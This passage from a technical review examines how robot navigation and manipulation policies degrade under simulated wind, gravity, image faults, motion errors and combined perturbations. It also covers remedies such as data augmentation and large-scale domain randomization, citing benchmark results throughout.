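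Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar gap between what a robot can do and what its policy does. In one test, they suddenly turned the robot so that the person it was following disappeared from view. A simple script that was given the direction of the turn could often find the person again using the robot's ordinary actions. The models turned back in the right direction barely more often than chance. Two of them contained information about the direction of the turn when they chose an action, but it had little effect on their choice.

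The robots in that study could still turn both ways, so the result doesn't show whether their models would find the eleven-turn detour. It does suggest that such failures can come from training rather than the robot's limits. When the team trained Uni-NaVid further, on data equal to 1.7% of its original training set, its success after losing sight of the person rose by 5 to 22 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave their agents extra training only for image faults, so it remains unknown how quickly an agent could learn to work around a broken turn.

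## Wind and gravity in simulated manipulation

Outside forces can change the effect of a robot arm's actions. Choi and colleagues varied two such forces, wind and gravity, in their Meta-World tests. Gravity hardly differs from place to place, so changing it mainly stands in for errors in an object's expected weight, as when a robot trained with an empty bottle has to lift a full one. The substitute is imperfect because a full bottle is also harder to speed up and slow down, while stronger gravity only makes the bottle heavier.

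How much either force matters depends on two details of the simulation: whether the simulated air has any density, and what moves the arm.

### How MuJoCo simulates the two forces

In MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Meta-World, gravity is a single acceleration that applies to every body in the scene. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a default of 9.81 m/s² downwards, as on Earth. A 100 g block weighs 0.98 newtons at this setting. Doubling the setting doubles the weight of everything, including the robot arm.

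Wind works less directly. The setting is the velocity of the medium around the bodies, which is normally air. MuJoCo subtracts this velocity from each body's own velocity and uses the difference to compute the forces on the body. One of them is viscous resistance, for which MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* gives the formula

$$F_{\text{viscous}} = -6\pi\beta r\,(v - w)$$

where $\beta$ is the medium's viscosity, $r$ is the body's average radius, $v$ is its velocity and $w$ is the wind. The other main force is drag, which grows with the square of the relative speed. For a block that faces the wind, it is roughly

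$$F_{\text{drag}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho A\,|v - w|^2$$

where $\rho$ is the medium's density and $A$ is the area of the side facing the wind.

The medium's density and viscosity both default to zero, so it produces no drag or viscous resistance. Changing only the wind setting therefore has no effect on the robot or the objects, however strong the wind. Simulating wind also requires giving the medium a nonzero density or viscosity.

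Even with realistic air, the forces are small. At an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, a wind of 8 m/s (a fresh breeze) exerts about 0.1 N of drag on a 100 g block with 5 cm sides. This is a tenth of the block's weight, so the block stays where it is unless the table is very slippery. The viscous force is more than a thousand times smaller. Wind speed means little without the fluid's density, since the same flow in water, which is about 800 times as dense as air, would push with about 80 N and sweep the block away.

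### What moves the hand in Meta-World

In many simulated robots, the policy sets the force of each motor. If gravity doubles, the same forces no longer hold the arm up, and it drops. In Meta-World, according to the documentation page *Action Space*, the first three numbers of an action shift a "mocap" body and do not act on any joint. Mocap is short for motion capture, and MuJoCo uses the term for a body whose position a program sets directly, so no force in the simulation can move it.

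The robot's hand follows this body. Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, hosts a modified copy of Meta-World's environment code, in which the base class for the Sawyer robot serves environments that "use mocap for XYZ control". When it starts, the code resets the "welds" that tie the hand to the mocap body. Each action moves the mocap body a little, and the weld, which in MuJoCo acts like a very stiff spring with damping, pulls the hand and the rest of the arm after it.

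The weld shields the arm from both wind and gravity. Under stronger gravity, the hand sinks until the weld's pull balances the extra weight. If the hand hangs 1 mm below the commanded position under normal gravity, it will hang about 2 mm below under double gravity. The weld supplies the extra force automatically, so the policy doesn't need to. Wind can also shift the hand only slightly.

Loose objects and objects in the gripper have no such protection. The fourth number of the action drives the two fingers through ordinary joints, so the grip has limited strength. If it can hold at most three times a block's normal weight, the block will slip out once gravity more than triples.

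| Part of the scene | Stronger gravity | Stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | hangs slightly lower | shifts slightly |
| Object in the gripper | more likely to slip | pulls slightly to one side |
| Object on the table | harder to push, and stops sooner after a push | slides if it is light enough |
| Falling object | lands sooner | lands to one side |
| Door on vertical hinges | swings almost as before | may swing by itself |

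The effect of wind or gravity should depend heavily on the task. In the reach task, the hand only has to get to a point in space, so neither force should matter much. When the robot has to lift a peg and insert it into a hole, a change in gravity could make it drop the peg.

### ConPE's expert data

The only direct evidence on wind and gravity from the ConPE study comes from the scripted expert's episodes in the ten example domains.

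| Examples | Wind | Gravity | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camera positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48 | 315.48 |
| Five with a changed colour or camera | 0.0 | 1.0 | 48 | 315.48 |
| Changed gravity | 0.0 | 9.0 | 35 | 199.14 |
| Changed wind | 8.0 | 1.0 | 56 | 387.49 |
| No apparent change | 0.0 | 1.0 | 41 | 252.86 |

The example with higher gravity takes 13 fewer steps than usual, and the one with wind takes 8 more. The 8-step difference is poor evidence that wind slows the arm, because the last example takes 7 fewer steps than usual even though it seems to have default settings. Choi and colleagues don't explain why.

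The gravity values are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no units. If they are in m/s², 9.0 is close to normal gravity, and most of the examples took place in near-weightlessness. If they are multiples of normal gravity, 9.0 is extremely strong. Either way, 0.0 and 1.0 are different conditions, yet the expert's reward under both is the same to two decimal places. A stiff weld would make the results similar, but probably not this similar. The gravity setting may not have taken effect in these examples, or the table may list it incorrectly.

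The wind value has the same problem, and the table has no column for density or viscosity. If both stayed at zero, the wind had no effect, and something else caused the 8 extra steps.

Total reward rises by 53.72 from 35 to 41 steps, or 8.95 per extra step. The rate is again 8.95 from 41 to 48 steps and 9.00 from 48 to 56, while the first 35 steps earn an average of only 5.69 each. One would expect this pattern if the hand followed nearly the same path every time, arrived near the target, and then collected a steady reward until the episode ended. The episodes may simply have stopped at different times, since the unexplained 41-step example fits the same pattern, though wind might have delayed the end by holding the hand just outside the target.

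ConPE's success rates for learned policies pool wind and gravity with colour and camera changes. They show that these combinations are harmful, but not how much of the loss either force causes. For reach, their share is probably small, since the weld protects the hand and the task doesn't involve moving an object. This fits ConPE's results on reach in unseen domains, where success is 86.7% with visual prompts and 66.7% for the frozen-CLIP baseline. The prompts change only how the encoder processes images, so at least those 20 percentage points of the loss were probably visual.

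### Walking robots under changed gravity

Studies that vary gravity and wind but not the images mostly use walking robots. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, collects more than 60 tasks and lets researchers disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. Most of the tasks run in MuJoCo and three in Box2D, a simpler 2D physics engine. None come from Meta-World or AI2-THOR.

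For gravity and wind, Gu and colleagues used Ant, a four-legged robot that has to walk forward. Both forces rise and fall together during training:

$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i) \qquad w_i = 1.0 + 0.2\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

Here $i$ is the training episode number. Gravity oscillates between one and two times its normal value, and wind between 0.8 and 1.2, with a full cycle about every 13 episodes. A separate test on Hopper, a one-legged robot, varied the lengths of the torso and foot instead.

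Both robots were trained with OMPO, a reinforcement-learning method designed for changing conditions. In both tests, OMPO collected clearly less reward than in a constant environment. The paper shows this only as learning curves, so it gives no exact figure for the drop.

Gravity and wind always change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but gravity probably caused most of the drop in performance. The paper's sample code sets gravity and wind but not density or viscosity, so it is unclear whether the wind had any effect. If the density was that of air, a wind of about 1 m/s would exert only 1/64 the force of the 8 m/s breeze in the earlier example. The change in gravity doubled the robot's weight.

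The result also differs from the tests in ConPE and Factor World because the disturbance was present throughout training, so the loss reflects how hard it is to learn in a changing world. A policy trained under normal gravity might lose more if it were first exposed to double gravity during testing. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern with noise on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Random noise in the robot's actions or observations reduced the reward of PPO, a standard learning method, and the reward fell especially quickly when the noise was added only during testing.

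Robust Gymnasium includes robot arms, from a set of tasks called robosuite, but the arm experiments change the layout and colours of the scene, so they provide no evidence about gravity or wind. In one experiment, the distance to a door and the height of its handle vary together, and in another, the position and colour of an object vary together. A method called RSC kept its rewards steadier than two others in these tests.

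The benchmark can also search for harmful disturbances rather than draw them at random. In one test, a large language model used Ant's current state and reward to choose how to falsify the state given to the policy. This lowered the reward more than random noise did. The same approach could search for the worst combination of wind and gravity, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

The gravity and wind tests build on *OMPO* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method of the same name. Its experiments used Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged, human-shaped robot. In one experiment, the robots learned partly under normal conditions and partly in a target environment with double gravity and a headwind of 1 m/s. In another, gravity varied at every step between half and twice its normal value, and the headwind between 0 and 1.5 m/s. OMPO outperformed the comparison methods in both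 experiments, but here too gravity and wind changed together.

Results from legged robots are a poor guide to how gravity affects Meta-World. Ant's policy sets the forces at the joints, so the robot must push twice as hard to stand up under double gravity. In Meta-World, the weld supplies whatever force the arm needs because the policy only sets a position. Doubling gravity could therefore greatly reduce performance on Ant but have almost no effect on the reach task.

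### Changed dynamics in Meta-World

Luo and colleagues also ran OMPO on Meta-World tasks. On the hammer task it succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for SAC, a widely used method. But these experiments are about randomness, such as noise in a robot's actions, and don't change gravity or wind.

*One-shot Imitation in a Non-Stationary Environment via Multi-Modal Skill* (2024) changes the dynamics in a way that the weld can't cancel. Its version of Meta-World puts several objects on one desk, and the robot must complete several subtasks in a fixed order. At each step, the environment adds an offset $w_t$ to the action before carrying it out:

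$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,\; a_t + w_t)$$

The offset changes over time. It shifts the commanded position, so the weld pulls the hand to the wrong place. If the offset stayed at 0.1 in one direction, on a scale where a full-sized movement is 1, an arm that didn't correct for it would be five full movements off course after 50 steps. For a Meta-World arm, this effect is closer to a navigation robot's drift than any realistic wind would be.

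A policy that can estimate the offset can cancel it by subtracting it from each action, as long as the corrected action stays within the allowed range. The policy in this study gets 140 numbers describing the arm and the objects, so it doesn't have to measure small movements from images.

Zhang and colleagues varied friction and other factors for FAME in 2026, but not gravity or wind. None of these studies measures how much the performance of an image-based Meta-World policy drops when only gravity or only wind changes. Such a test would need a task in which the robot carries or releases an object, a stated air density, and a scripted expert for comparison.

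### What one image can't show

A block resting on a table looks the same whether gravity is 5 or 20 m/s². A policy that receives only the current image must therefore choose its action in the same way in both worlds, even if one requires a firmer grip. Neither a better encoder nor a visual prompt can solve this problem, because the image doesn't show how strong gravity is.

In principle, a hanging cloth or a sagging arm could reveal the strength of a force in a single image. In Meta-World, the weld makes this unlikely. If an image 84 pixels wide shows a metre of the scene, each pixel covers about 12 mm, so the policy could hardly detect the hand hanging a millimetre lower.

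A history of images can provide the missing information. Two images show how fast an object is moving, and three show how its speed is changing. If $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the heights of a falling object in three images taken $\Delta t$ seconds apart, then

$$g \approx -\frac{y_2 - 2y_1 + y_0}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

If the gripper drops a block at the first image and the images are 0.05 seconds apart, the block has fallen 1.2 cm by the second image and 4.9 cm by the third under normal gravity. Under double gravity, it has fallen 2.5 cm and 9.8 cm. The standard numerical input in Meta-World covers only the current and previous steps, so an agent can use it to calculate an object's speed but not its acceleration.

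More images help the policy detect a change in gravity only if they show something that responds to it. While the hand moves through empty space, the weld keeps the change from visibly affecting its motion, and the objects on the table stay still. The first useful evidence may come when an object starts to slip as the robot lifts it, which may be too late for the attempt to succeed. An offset to the action is much easier to detect, because a single step is enough to estimate it. If the policy commanded a movement of 0.5 and the hand moved by 0.7, the offset was about 0.2.

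OMPO relies on the same kind of information during training. It trains a separate network to distinguish recent experience from old, using examples that each consist of a state, an action and the state that followed. All three matter because a change in gravity alters the state that an action leads to. When Luo and colleagues removed this network, learning on Hopper became erratic and stalled if the robot's body differed between the two environments.

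A policy doesn't always need to identify the force. If its observations show that a pushed block has stopped short, it can push again, just as a navigation agent can correct its course without identifying why it drifted. Identifying the force matters most when the robot has only one attempt, for example when it drops a ball into a basket in a strong wind.

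## Several perturbations at once, and how episodes fail

A robot in a real home may have a dirty lens, a slipping wheel and poor lighting at the same time. If two perturbations together do no more harm than the worse one alone, tests of single perturbations are a good guide to how the robot will perform. If the harm adds up, those tests make the robot look more robust than it is.

To judge a combined result, it helps to know what success rate to expect if the two perturbations act independently:

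$$P_{\text{independent}} = \frac{P_A \, P_B}{P_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the normal success rate, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the rates under each perturbation alone. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes normally, 60% with blurred images and 75% with drift. Drift alone reduces its success rate by one-sixth, so with both blur and drift it should succeed in five-sixths of 60%, or 50%. A result near 60% would mean drift adds nothing to the harm from blur, while a result far below 50% would mean each makes the other worse.

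### Image faults with motion errors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined three image faults with two motion errors, drift and random bias, which varies the size of every step and turn. The table gives PointNav success rates for agents that use only colour images, with the image faults at their highest severity.

| Image fault | No motion error | Random bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
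| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 76.5% | 74.3% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The combined results stay close to those for the image fault alone. They are also within 4 points of the values expected if the two faults acted independently, such as 65.3% for speckle noise with drift. The test can't show whether the image fault dominates or the faults act independently, because drift alone lowers performance by only 3 points. It shows that adding a mild motion error to a badly damaged image doesn't make performance collapse, probably because the agent can still correct its course with the GPS and compass.

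The motion error is the harder of the two perturbations for the agent with a clean depth sensor. The agent's success rate is between 94.4% and 97.2% in all six combinations, about the same as with the motion error alone.

In ObjectNav, the most severe image faults leave the colour-only agent with a success rate below 10%, so a second perturbation can't lower it much further. The combined effect is easier to see at the milder level 3, where adding drift lowers success from 15.6% to 14.2% under defocus blur and from 14.9% to 13.5% under speckle noise. These drops are almost exactly what would be expected if drift and the image faults affected success independently.

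A few combinations don't fit this pattern. In PointNav, success under level 3 defocus blur with drift is 89.7%, 2 points below the prediction that assumes independent effects. PyRobot's motion noise, however, raises success under the most severe defocus blur from 75.8% to 79.3%. Perhaps the irregular movement sometimes frees an agent that is stuck against furniture, but the team didn't test this.

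Newer work has added little on such combinations. Jiang and colleagues tested many image faults in 2026 but left movement errors to future work.

### Pairs of factors in Factor World

For the robot arm, Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of their seven factors. They compared each pair with the harder of its two factors:

$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

If a policy succeeds in 60% of episodes with new table textures, 80% with new distractor objects and 57% with both, the change relative to new textures alone is (57 − 60)/60, or −5%. A change of zero means that the second factor adds no harm.

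In 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%. Two of the remaining five pairs, object texture with distractors and lighting with distractors, were easier than the harder factor alone. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8% with new table textures alone, 55.6% when the background also changed, and 50.0% when new distractors were added instead. If each combination had 36 trials, as the table textures did, each differed from table textures alone by one trial.

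Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can study the factors separately. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their measure gives small numbers for mild factors even when the harm does add up. If two factors act independently and $B$ is the milder one, the measure simplifies to

$$\frac{P_B}{P_0} - 1$$

which is the relative loss from the milder factor alone. A factor that costs 5% of successes by itself would therefore produce a result of −5%, well within the 6% band. With 100 training environments, every factor in Factor World had a gap below 10 points, so many pairs could fall within or near this band without any special ability to handle combinations.

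Small losses also compound. If the hardest factor is present and each of the other six reduces the remaining successes by 6%, the policy keeps $0.94^6$, or 69%, of the successes it had with the hardest factor alone.

### How two changes can cancel out

Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a block by 2.5 cm and still pick it up. A shifted camera makes the hand aim 2 cm too far to the right, and a motion error moves it 2 cm to the left or right. The gripper can tolerate either error alone, but together they put the hand 4 cm off if the motion error is to the right, and on target if it is to the left. If each error were 1 cm, the gripper would succeed in every case. A test with small perturbations can therefore miss failures that the same two perturbations cause together when they are larger.

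An average can hide such changes. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) looked for them in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They tested 400 set-ups with six perturbations, first one at a time and then all at once with the same values. The perturbations affected the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, movements and instruction wording.

One of the policies was OpenVLA-OFT, a large model that turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. At medium severity, 13.5% of the set-ups succeeded under each of the six perturbations alone but failed when all six were applied together. Another 13.75% failed under at least one perturbation alone but succeeded under all six together. The outcome therefore changed in more than a quarter of the set-ups, but the overall success rate hardly shows this because the two groups are almost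 the same size.

When mild perturbations were combined, a model called VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the tests. Three-quarters of those failures came in set-ups where it had succeeded under each perturbation separately.

### Larger shifts and more factors

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT on 15 pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials for each. Following Factor World's measure, it compared success under each pair with success under the harder of the two perturbations alone, and found relative drops of 18% to 51%. The largest drop came from combining a new camera view with a new starting pose for the arm. Success was 57.3% with the new view, 39.1% with the new pose and 19.1% with both.

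Most of this extra harm would be expected if the perturbations acted independently. Sawada and Kasahara measured a normal success rate of 96.7% for the same model, so the predicted rate for the worst pair is about 23%. Success rates for all 15 pairs were lower than predicted, though, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. Large perturbations therefore seem to make each other's effects somewhat worse.

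Differences in training may explain part of the contrast with Factor World. Xie and colleagues trained their policies in environments that varied in every factor, whereas the tested version of OpenVLA-OFT had learned from standard LIBERO demonstrations. The individual perturbations in LIBERO-Plus also did more harm, so their combined harm could be greater.

Changing more than two factors at once can severely reduce success. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), another robot-arm benchmark, varies up to 14 factors, including colours, textures, object sizes and camera pose. Changing them all at once cut the success of every trained model by at least 75%, including models that build a 3D picture of the scene, which were affected much less by most single factors. Independent factors could produce such a drop without any special interaction, since 14 factors that each reduced success by 10% would leave only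 23% of the original successes.

Part of the loss may come from the task itself. PerAct, one of the 3D models, succeeded in 34.5% of normal episodes and 6.4% with everything changed. Training it on fully changed scenes raised its success rate in them to 27.5%, still 7 points below normal. The same may apply to FAME's tests, which change up to five factors.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), five models succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes when the opening an object had to fit into was altered, and in 87% to 99% when an object was recoloured. With both changes, all five succeeded in only 9% to 13%. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so these rates are close to what a model would score by succeeding at one task and failing the rest. It would be odd for five different models to share such a specific weakness, and the combined changes may have made most of the tasks impossible. Running a scripted expert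 on the same scenes could show whether they did.

### How errors build up

A perturbation often has only a small effect on a single step. Suppose a blurred image hides the edge of a doorway, and the agent makes a 30-degree turn too early. On its next step, it hits the door frame. The camera now shows a close-up of painted wood, which the agent rarely saw late in training because it had learned to avoid door frames. The policy is less reliable in unfamiliar positions, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

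Even without this feedback, small risks add up over an episode. If each step has a chance $\varepsilon$ of a mistake that the agent can't recover from, the chance of completing $N$ steps is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

An agent with a 1% risk of a mistake at each step completes 90% of 10-step routes but only 67% of 40-step routes. If each mistake also makes the next one more likely, the success rate falls faster as routes get longer.

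This fits RobustNav's finding that faults do more harm over longer distances. With speckle noise and drift, the PointNav agent with colour images succeeds in 88.7% of easy episodes, 59.5% of medium ones and 41.3% of hard ones, which have the longest routes. With the same combination in ObjectNav, the agent succeeds 46% as often as normal in easy episodes but only 7% as often in hard ones.

These figures don't prove that one error makes the next more likely, because a constant risk per step would also cause more failures on longer routes. LIBERO-Plus gives more direct evidence that unfamiliar positions cause failures. When the arm started in a different pose, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 39.1%, even though the images were undamaged and the arm responded normally to commands. A perturbation that pushes an arm into an unusual pose halfway through a task could do similar harm.

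### Collisions and distance to the target

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also recorded how their agents behaved under defocus blur, speckle noise, drift, and drift combined with either blur or noise. They counted failed actions, which in their simulator mean the agent hit something, and measured the closest the agent came to the target during each episode.

Agents generally collided more often under these faults. Adding drift to a damaged image caused even more collisions, although it barely changed PointNav's success rate. The extra collisions would matter for a real robot, which can break things even if it later reaches its target.

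The agents' minimum distance from the target during an episode was also larger with an image fault or drift than in normal conditions, and largest with both. Many failures therefore begin well before the agent has to decide whether to stop.

### Stopping too early or not at all

An agent can also fail by ending the episode when the target is out of range, or by continuing when the target is in range. For ObjectNav, "in range" means within 1 m and in view. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the first error as a share of the times the agent ended an episode, and the second as a share of the steps during which the target was in range.

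Both errors were much more common in ObjectNav than in PointNav, and ending too early became more common as the images got worse. To measure how much the stopping decision matters, the team added a perfect stopping rule, which ends the episode as soon as the target is in range. It made a significant difference only in ObjectNav. The next table shows the success rates of the agent with colour images after adding the reported gains.

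| Condition | Agent's own stopping | Gain | Perfect stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 31.1% | 7.1 points | 38.2% |
| Drift | 29.7% | 7.8 points | 37.4% |
| Defocus blur and drift | 4.6% | 13.9 points | 18.5% |

The last column is roughly the share of episodes in which the agent gets the target in range. In normal conditions, the agent succeeds in about 81% of these episodes (31.1 out of 38.2). With drift alone it succeeds in 79%, but with both blur and drift it succeeds in only 25%. Drift leaves the images clean, so blur is probably what ruins the decision.

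The blurred agent gets the target in range about half as often as normal, and when it does, it usually fails to stop. If it stopped as reliably as normal, its success rate would rise from 4.6% to about 15%. If it instead got the target in range as often as normal but its stopping did not improve, the rate would reach only about 9%. Recognising the target at the end seems to be the larger problem, but fixing it would not be enough to restore normal performance.

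This estimate may understate the importance of stopping, because the perfect rule supplies a missing "end" action but probably can't help an agent that ends the episode before reaching the target.

PointNav agents don't have this difficulty, because they can tell from their GPS and compass when they are close enough to the goal. A better stopping rule would barely help them, while ObjectNav agents need both better recognition and better navigation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate module that estimates their progress towards the goal, although it would also have to work on damaged images.

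The same weakness appears in agents that follow written directions. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) presents a way to reduce computation in such an agent. Five kinds of image corruption lowered the original agent's performance by 5% to 21% and the modified version's by 12% to 31%. In one example, the modified version reached the target but failed to stop. The researchers suspect their method mainly weakens recognition.

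Meta-World's robot arm never has to signal that it has finished, because the simulator checks whether the object is in the right place. Its failures must therefore come from its movements, such as reaching for the wrong spot or dropping an object.

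## Data augmentation, more varied training and adaptation after deployment

A policy often fails under new conditions because its training covered too narrow a range of them. Researchers can widen this range by altering the training images or the simulator. They can also let the agent keep learning in the new environment.

### Altered copies of the same image

Data augmentation changes each training image at random but keeps the action that goes with it. In imitation learning, the policy $\pi$ then learns to minimise the average of

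$$\ell\big(\pi(A(o)),\ a\big)$$

where $o$ is a recorded image, $A$ is a random alteration, $a$ is the expert's action, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's.

The most common alterations are random crops, random shifts and colour jitter. *CURL* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning from images, describes a typical method for cropping. The simulator renders 100 by 100 pixel images, and the software cuts an 84 by 84 window from each at a random position, which allows 289 versions of each image. If the policy receives several successive images at once, the software cuts the same window from all of them so that the scene doesn't appear to jump.

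For random shifts, Xie and colleagues add a 4-pixel border to an 84 by 84 image and crop the result at random to the original size. This moves the scene by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Colour jitter randomly changes the image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In Factor World, the first three change by up to 20% and the hue by up to 72 degrees.

Training on shifted copies of images should help with the aiming errors that a moved camera causes. Shifting an image does not change the correct action, so a policy that relies on a fixed mapping from image position to table position will do badly on the shifted copies. To do well, the policy has to use the block's position relative to something else in view, such as the robot's hand. If the image shows a metre of the table, a 4-pixel shift corresponds to about 5 cm.

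Augmentation only changes the finished image. It can't show the side of an object that the camera didn't capture, move a shadow or make the floor slippery.

### Augmentation in RobustNav

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a PointNav agent with random crops, random shifts and colour jitter, and tested it on four of their seven image faults. The table gives success rates for agents that use only colour images.

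| Training | No fault | Narrow view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| With augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |

The 29-point gain under the narrow view is by far the largest, and the team attributes it to the crops and shifts. If the software enlarges a crop to the original size, it looks like an image from a camera with a narrower field of view. Keeping only the middle 44% of the width and height would imitate RobustNav's narrow view almost exactly. The narrow view was therefore probably more familiar to this agent than the other faults, so the gain is weaker evidence of general robustness.

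None of the three alterations resembles blobs of dirt on the lens, so it isn't surprising that they don't help with spatter. It is less clear why performance under spatter drops by 10 points. With 1,100 test episodes, the drop is too large to come from the choice of episodes, but it could come from a difference between two training runs rather than from augmentation.

### Randomizing the simulator

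Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings during training, before the simulator renders an image. It can move lamps, cameras and tables, replace materials, or alter friction. The images then have correct shadows and perspective, and the correct action can change with the scene. If the table moves 5 cm to the right, the expert's demonstration moves with it. However, domain randomization requires a simulator and new training episodes, whereas augmentation also works on existing recordings from a real robot.

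Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) argue in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* that too little randomization may not cover the change the agent later meets, while too much makes the task hard to learn. In a simulated maze, they trained one agent in a single environment and another with 56 combinations of textures. The second agent needed twice as many training episodes, and it scored better with new walls but worse with new floors, ceilings and lights. However, scores varied so much between training runs that the individual comparisons are uncertain.

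They also found that training agents on one kind of visual variation may not help them handle another. When they put moving videos behind simulated robots, agents trained with random colours earned less reward than ordinary agents in five of eight tasks.

*A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) tested this more directly by randomizing one factor in training and a different one in the test. Policies trained with one kind of visual change worked reasonably well under another kind, but they had limited success with new table heights. Training with varied table heights, however, gave some resistance to visual changes. This may be because a new table height changes both the image and the movement the arm has to make, while a new colour changes only the image.

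### More training environments in Factor World

Factor World gives the clearest evidence that more varied training helps in Meta-World. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the largest generalization gap fell from about 40 percentage points to under 10. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same (in pick-place, 400 from each of 5 environments or 20 from each of 100), so the improvement must come from the variety of environments.

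Each new environment changed every factor at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy needs to train on 100 camera positions to cope with a new one, or whether training on 100 table textures would also help with that.

Augmentation also helped. On the real robot, random crops improved success most for new camera directions and new table textures. The gain for textures surprised Xie and colleagues, because a crop changes where things appear but not what the table looks like. In simulation, colour jitter helped with new textures on objects, tables and backgrounds.

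*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) offers a possible explanation for the effect of crops. It maps which parts of the image most affect an agent's decisions, and shows that agents trained with random crops rely on the robot's body and ignore irrelevant scenery. A policy that relies on the arm and the object should be less affected by a new tabletop. But the maps come from simulated walking and running robots, so the explanation is untested for an arm at a table.

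Much of the performance loss remained even with augmentation. The real robot's policy was trained with both crops and colour changes, yet its success rate was 45.8% with a new camera direction and 52.8% with new table textures.

### Pretrained encoders

Xie and colleagues also tried two pretrained encoders, CLIP and R3M (which was trained on videos of people). Policies with these encoders did well in their training environments but much worse in new ones. R3M generalized poorly to almost every factor except new distractor objects. CLIP did better than a small network trained from scratch when object textures changed, and about the same for most other factors.

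This is a little surprising, since both encoders learned from far more varied images than any robot dataset contains. But an encoder can represent a block accurately in every image and still produce different vectors when the camera moves. The policy has to learn which of these differences matter from the robot's demonstrations alone.

A newer comparison in Meta-World supports the same conclusion. For FAME, Zhang and colleagues paired each of several encoders with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The average success rate over nine tasks with one to five changed factors was 20.1% with ResNet, 19.7% with DINOv2, 17.8% with CLIP and 7.9% with R3M.

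No encoder was best on every task. R3M had the lowest average, but it reached 26.0% on the handle-pull task, where CLIP reached only 0.7%. The averages don't include the unchanged environment, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from the changed factors, but they suggest that switching to another general-purpose encoder is not enough. FAME's method, which adds a module for each factor, did better than all four encoders.

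### Robot data from other tasks

Demonstrations of other robot tasks were more useful than images without robots. Only 35.2% of the 115,000 demonstrations for the real robot came from the same setting as the tests. The rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser. When Xie and colleagues removed those other demonstrations, success stayed about the same in the original conditions but fell sharply under most of the changes.

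The full dataset is also almost three times as large as the part from the test setting, so its advantage could come from quantity as well as variety. To separate the two, the team drew a random sample of the same size as that part from the full dataset. About two-thirds of this sample must have come from other settings.

The two policies with equal amounts of data performed similarly under most changes, but with new distractor objects the policy trained on the mixture did much worse (44.4% against 75.0%). Data from other tasks is therefore worth adding to demonstrations of the task itself, but replacing some of those demonstrations with it doesn't improve performance. The result is still encouraging for teams that already have such data, because the policy trained on the mixture usually did just as well with far fewer demonstrations of the tested skill.

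### Randomization on a much larger scale

Factor World's 100 environments are few by current standards. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI trained a group of policies called MolmoBot on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in about 94,000 environments. The scenes come from a collection of indoor environments introduced in *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026). They run in MuJoCo and use some objects and materials from AI2-THOR.

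The MolmoBot team randomized the cameras, the surface materials, the friction and mass properties of objects, and the number, position, colour and strength of the lamps. They also added noise to the expert's movements so that the demonstrations included small errors and corrections. During training, they applied colour jitter, blur and other changes to the images.

The resulting policy never trained on data from a real robot. In 120 real pick-and-place trials in four rooms, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. The team also trained a model with the same design as the older π0. That model succeeded 46.7% of the time and π0 9.2%, so the training data probably explains much of the difference.

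In simulation, MolmoBot picked up 64.0% of objects with a camera near its usual place and 63.7% with a randomly placed camera. Its training included randomly placed cameras, so this doesn't test an unfamiliar kind of change, but it shows that a policy can learn to work from many viewpoints with little or no loss. A second camera on the robot's wrist probably made this easier.

One MolmoBot experiment seems to contradict Factor World. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, using more environments had little effect on success. This is probably because the two studies use "environment" differently. In Factor World, five training environments include only five camera positions and five lighting conditions. A MolmoBot environment is a whole house with several rooms, and the lighting and cameras also vary between episodes in the same house. Even the smallest number of houses tested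 may therefore provide enough visual variety.

MolmoBot shows that heavy randomization can produce policies that work in real rooms, even with a frozen encoder. In AI2-THOR navigation, training RING on a million random robot bodies similarly improved its tolerance of new cameras. But MolmoBot's data experiments varied only the number of demonstrations, object types and houses. They didn't turn off the randomization of lighting, friction or cameras one at a time, so the results don't show which of these matters most.

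### Learning without rewards after deployment

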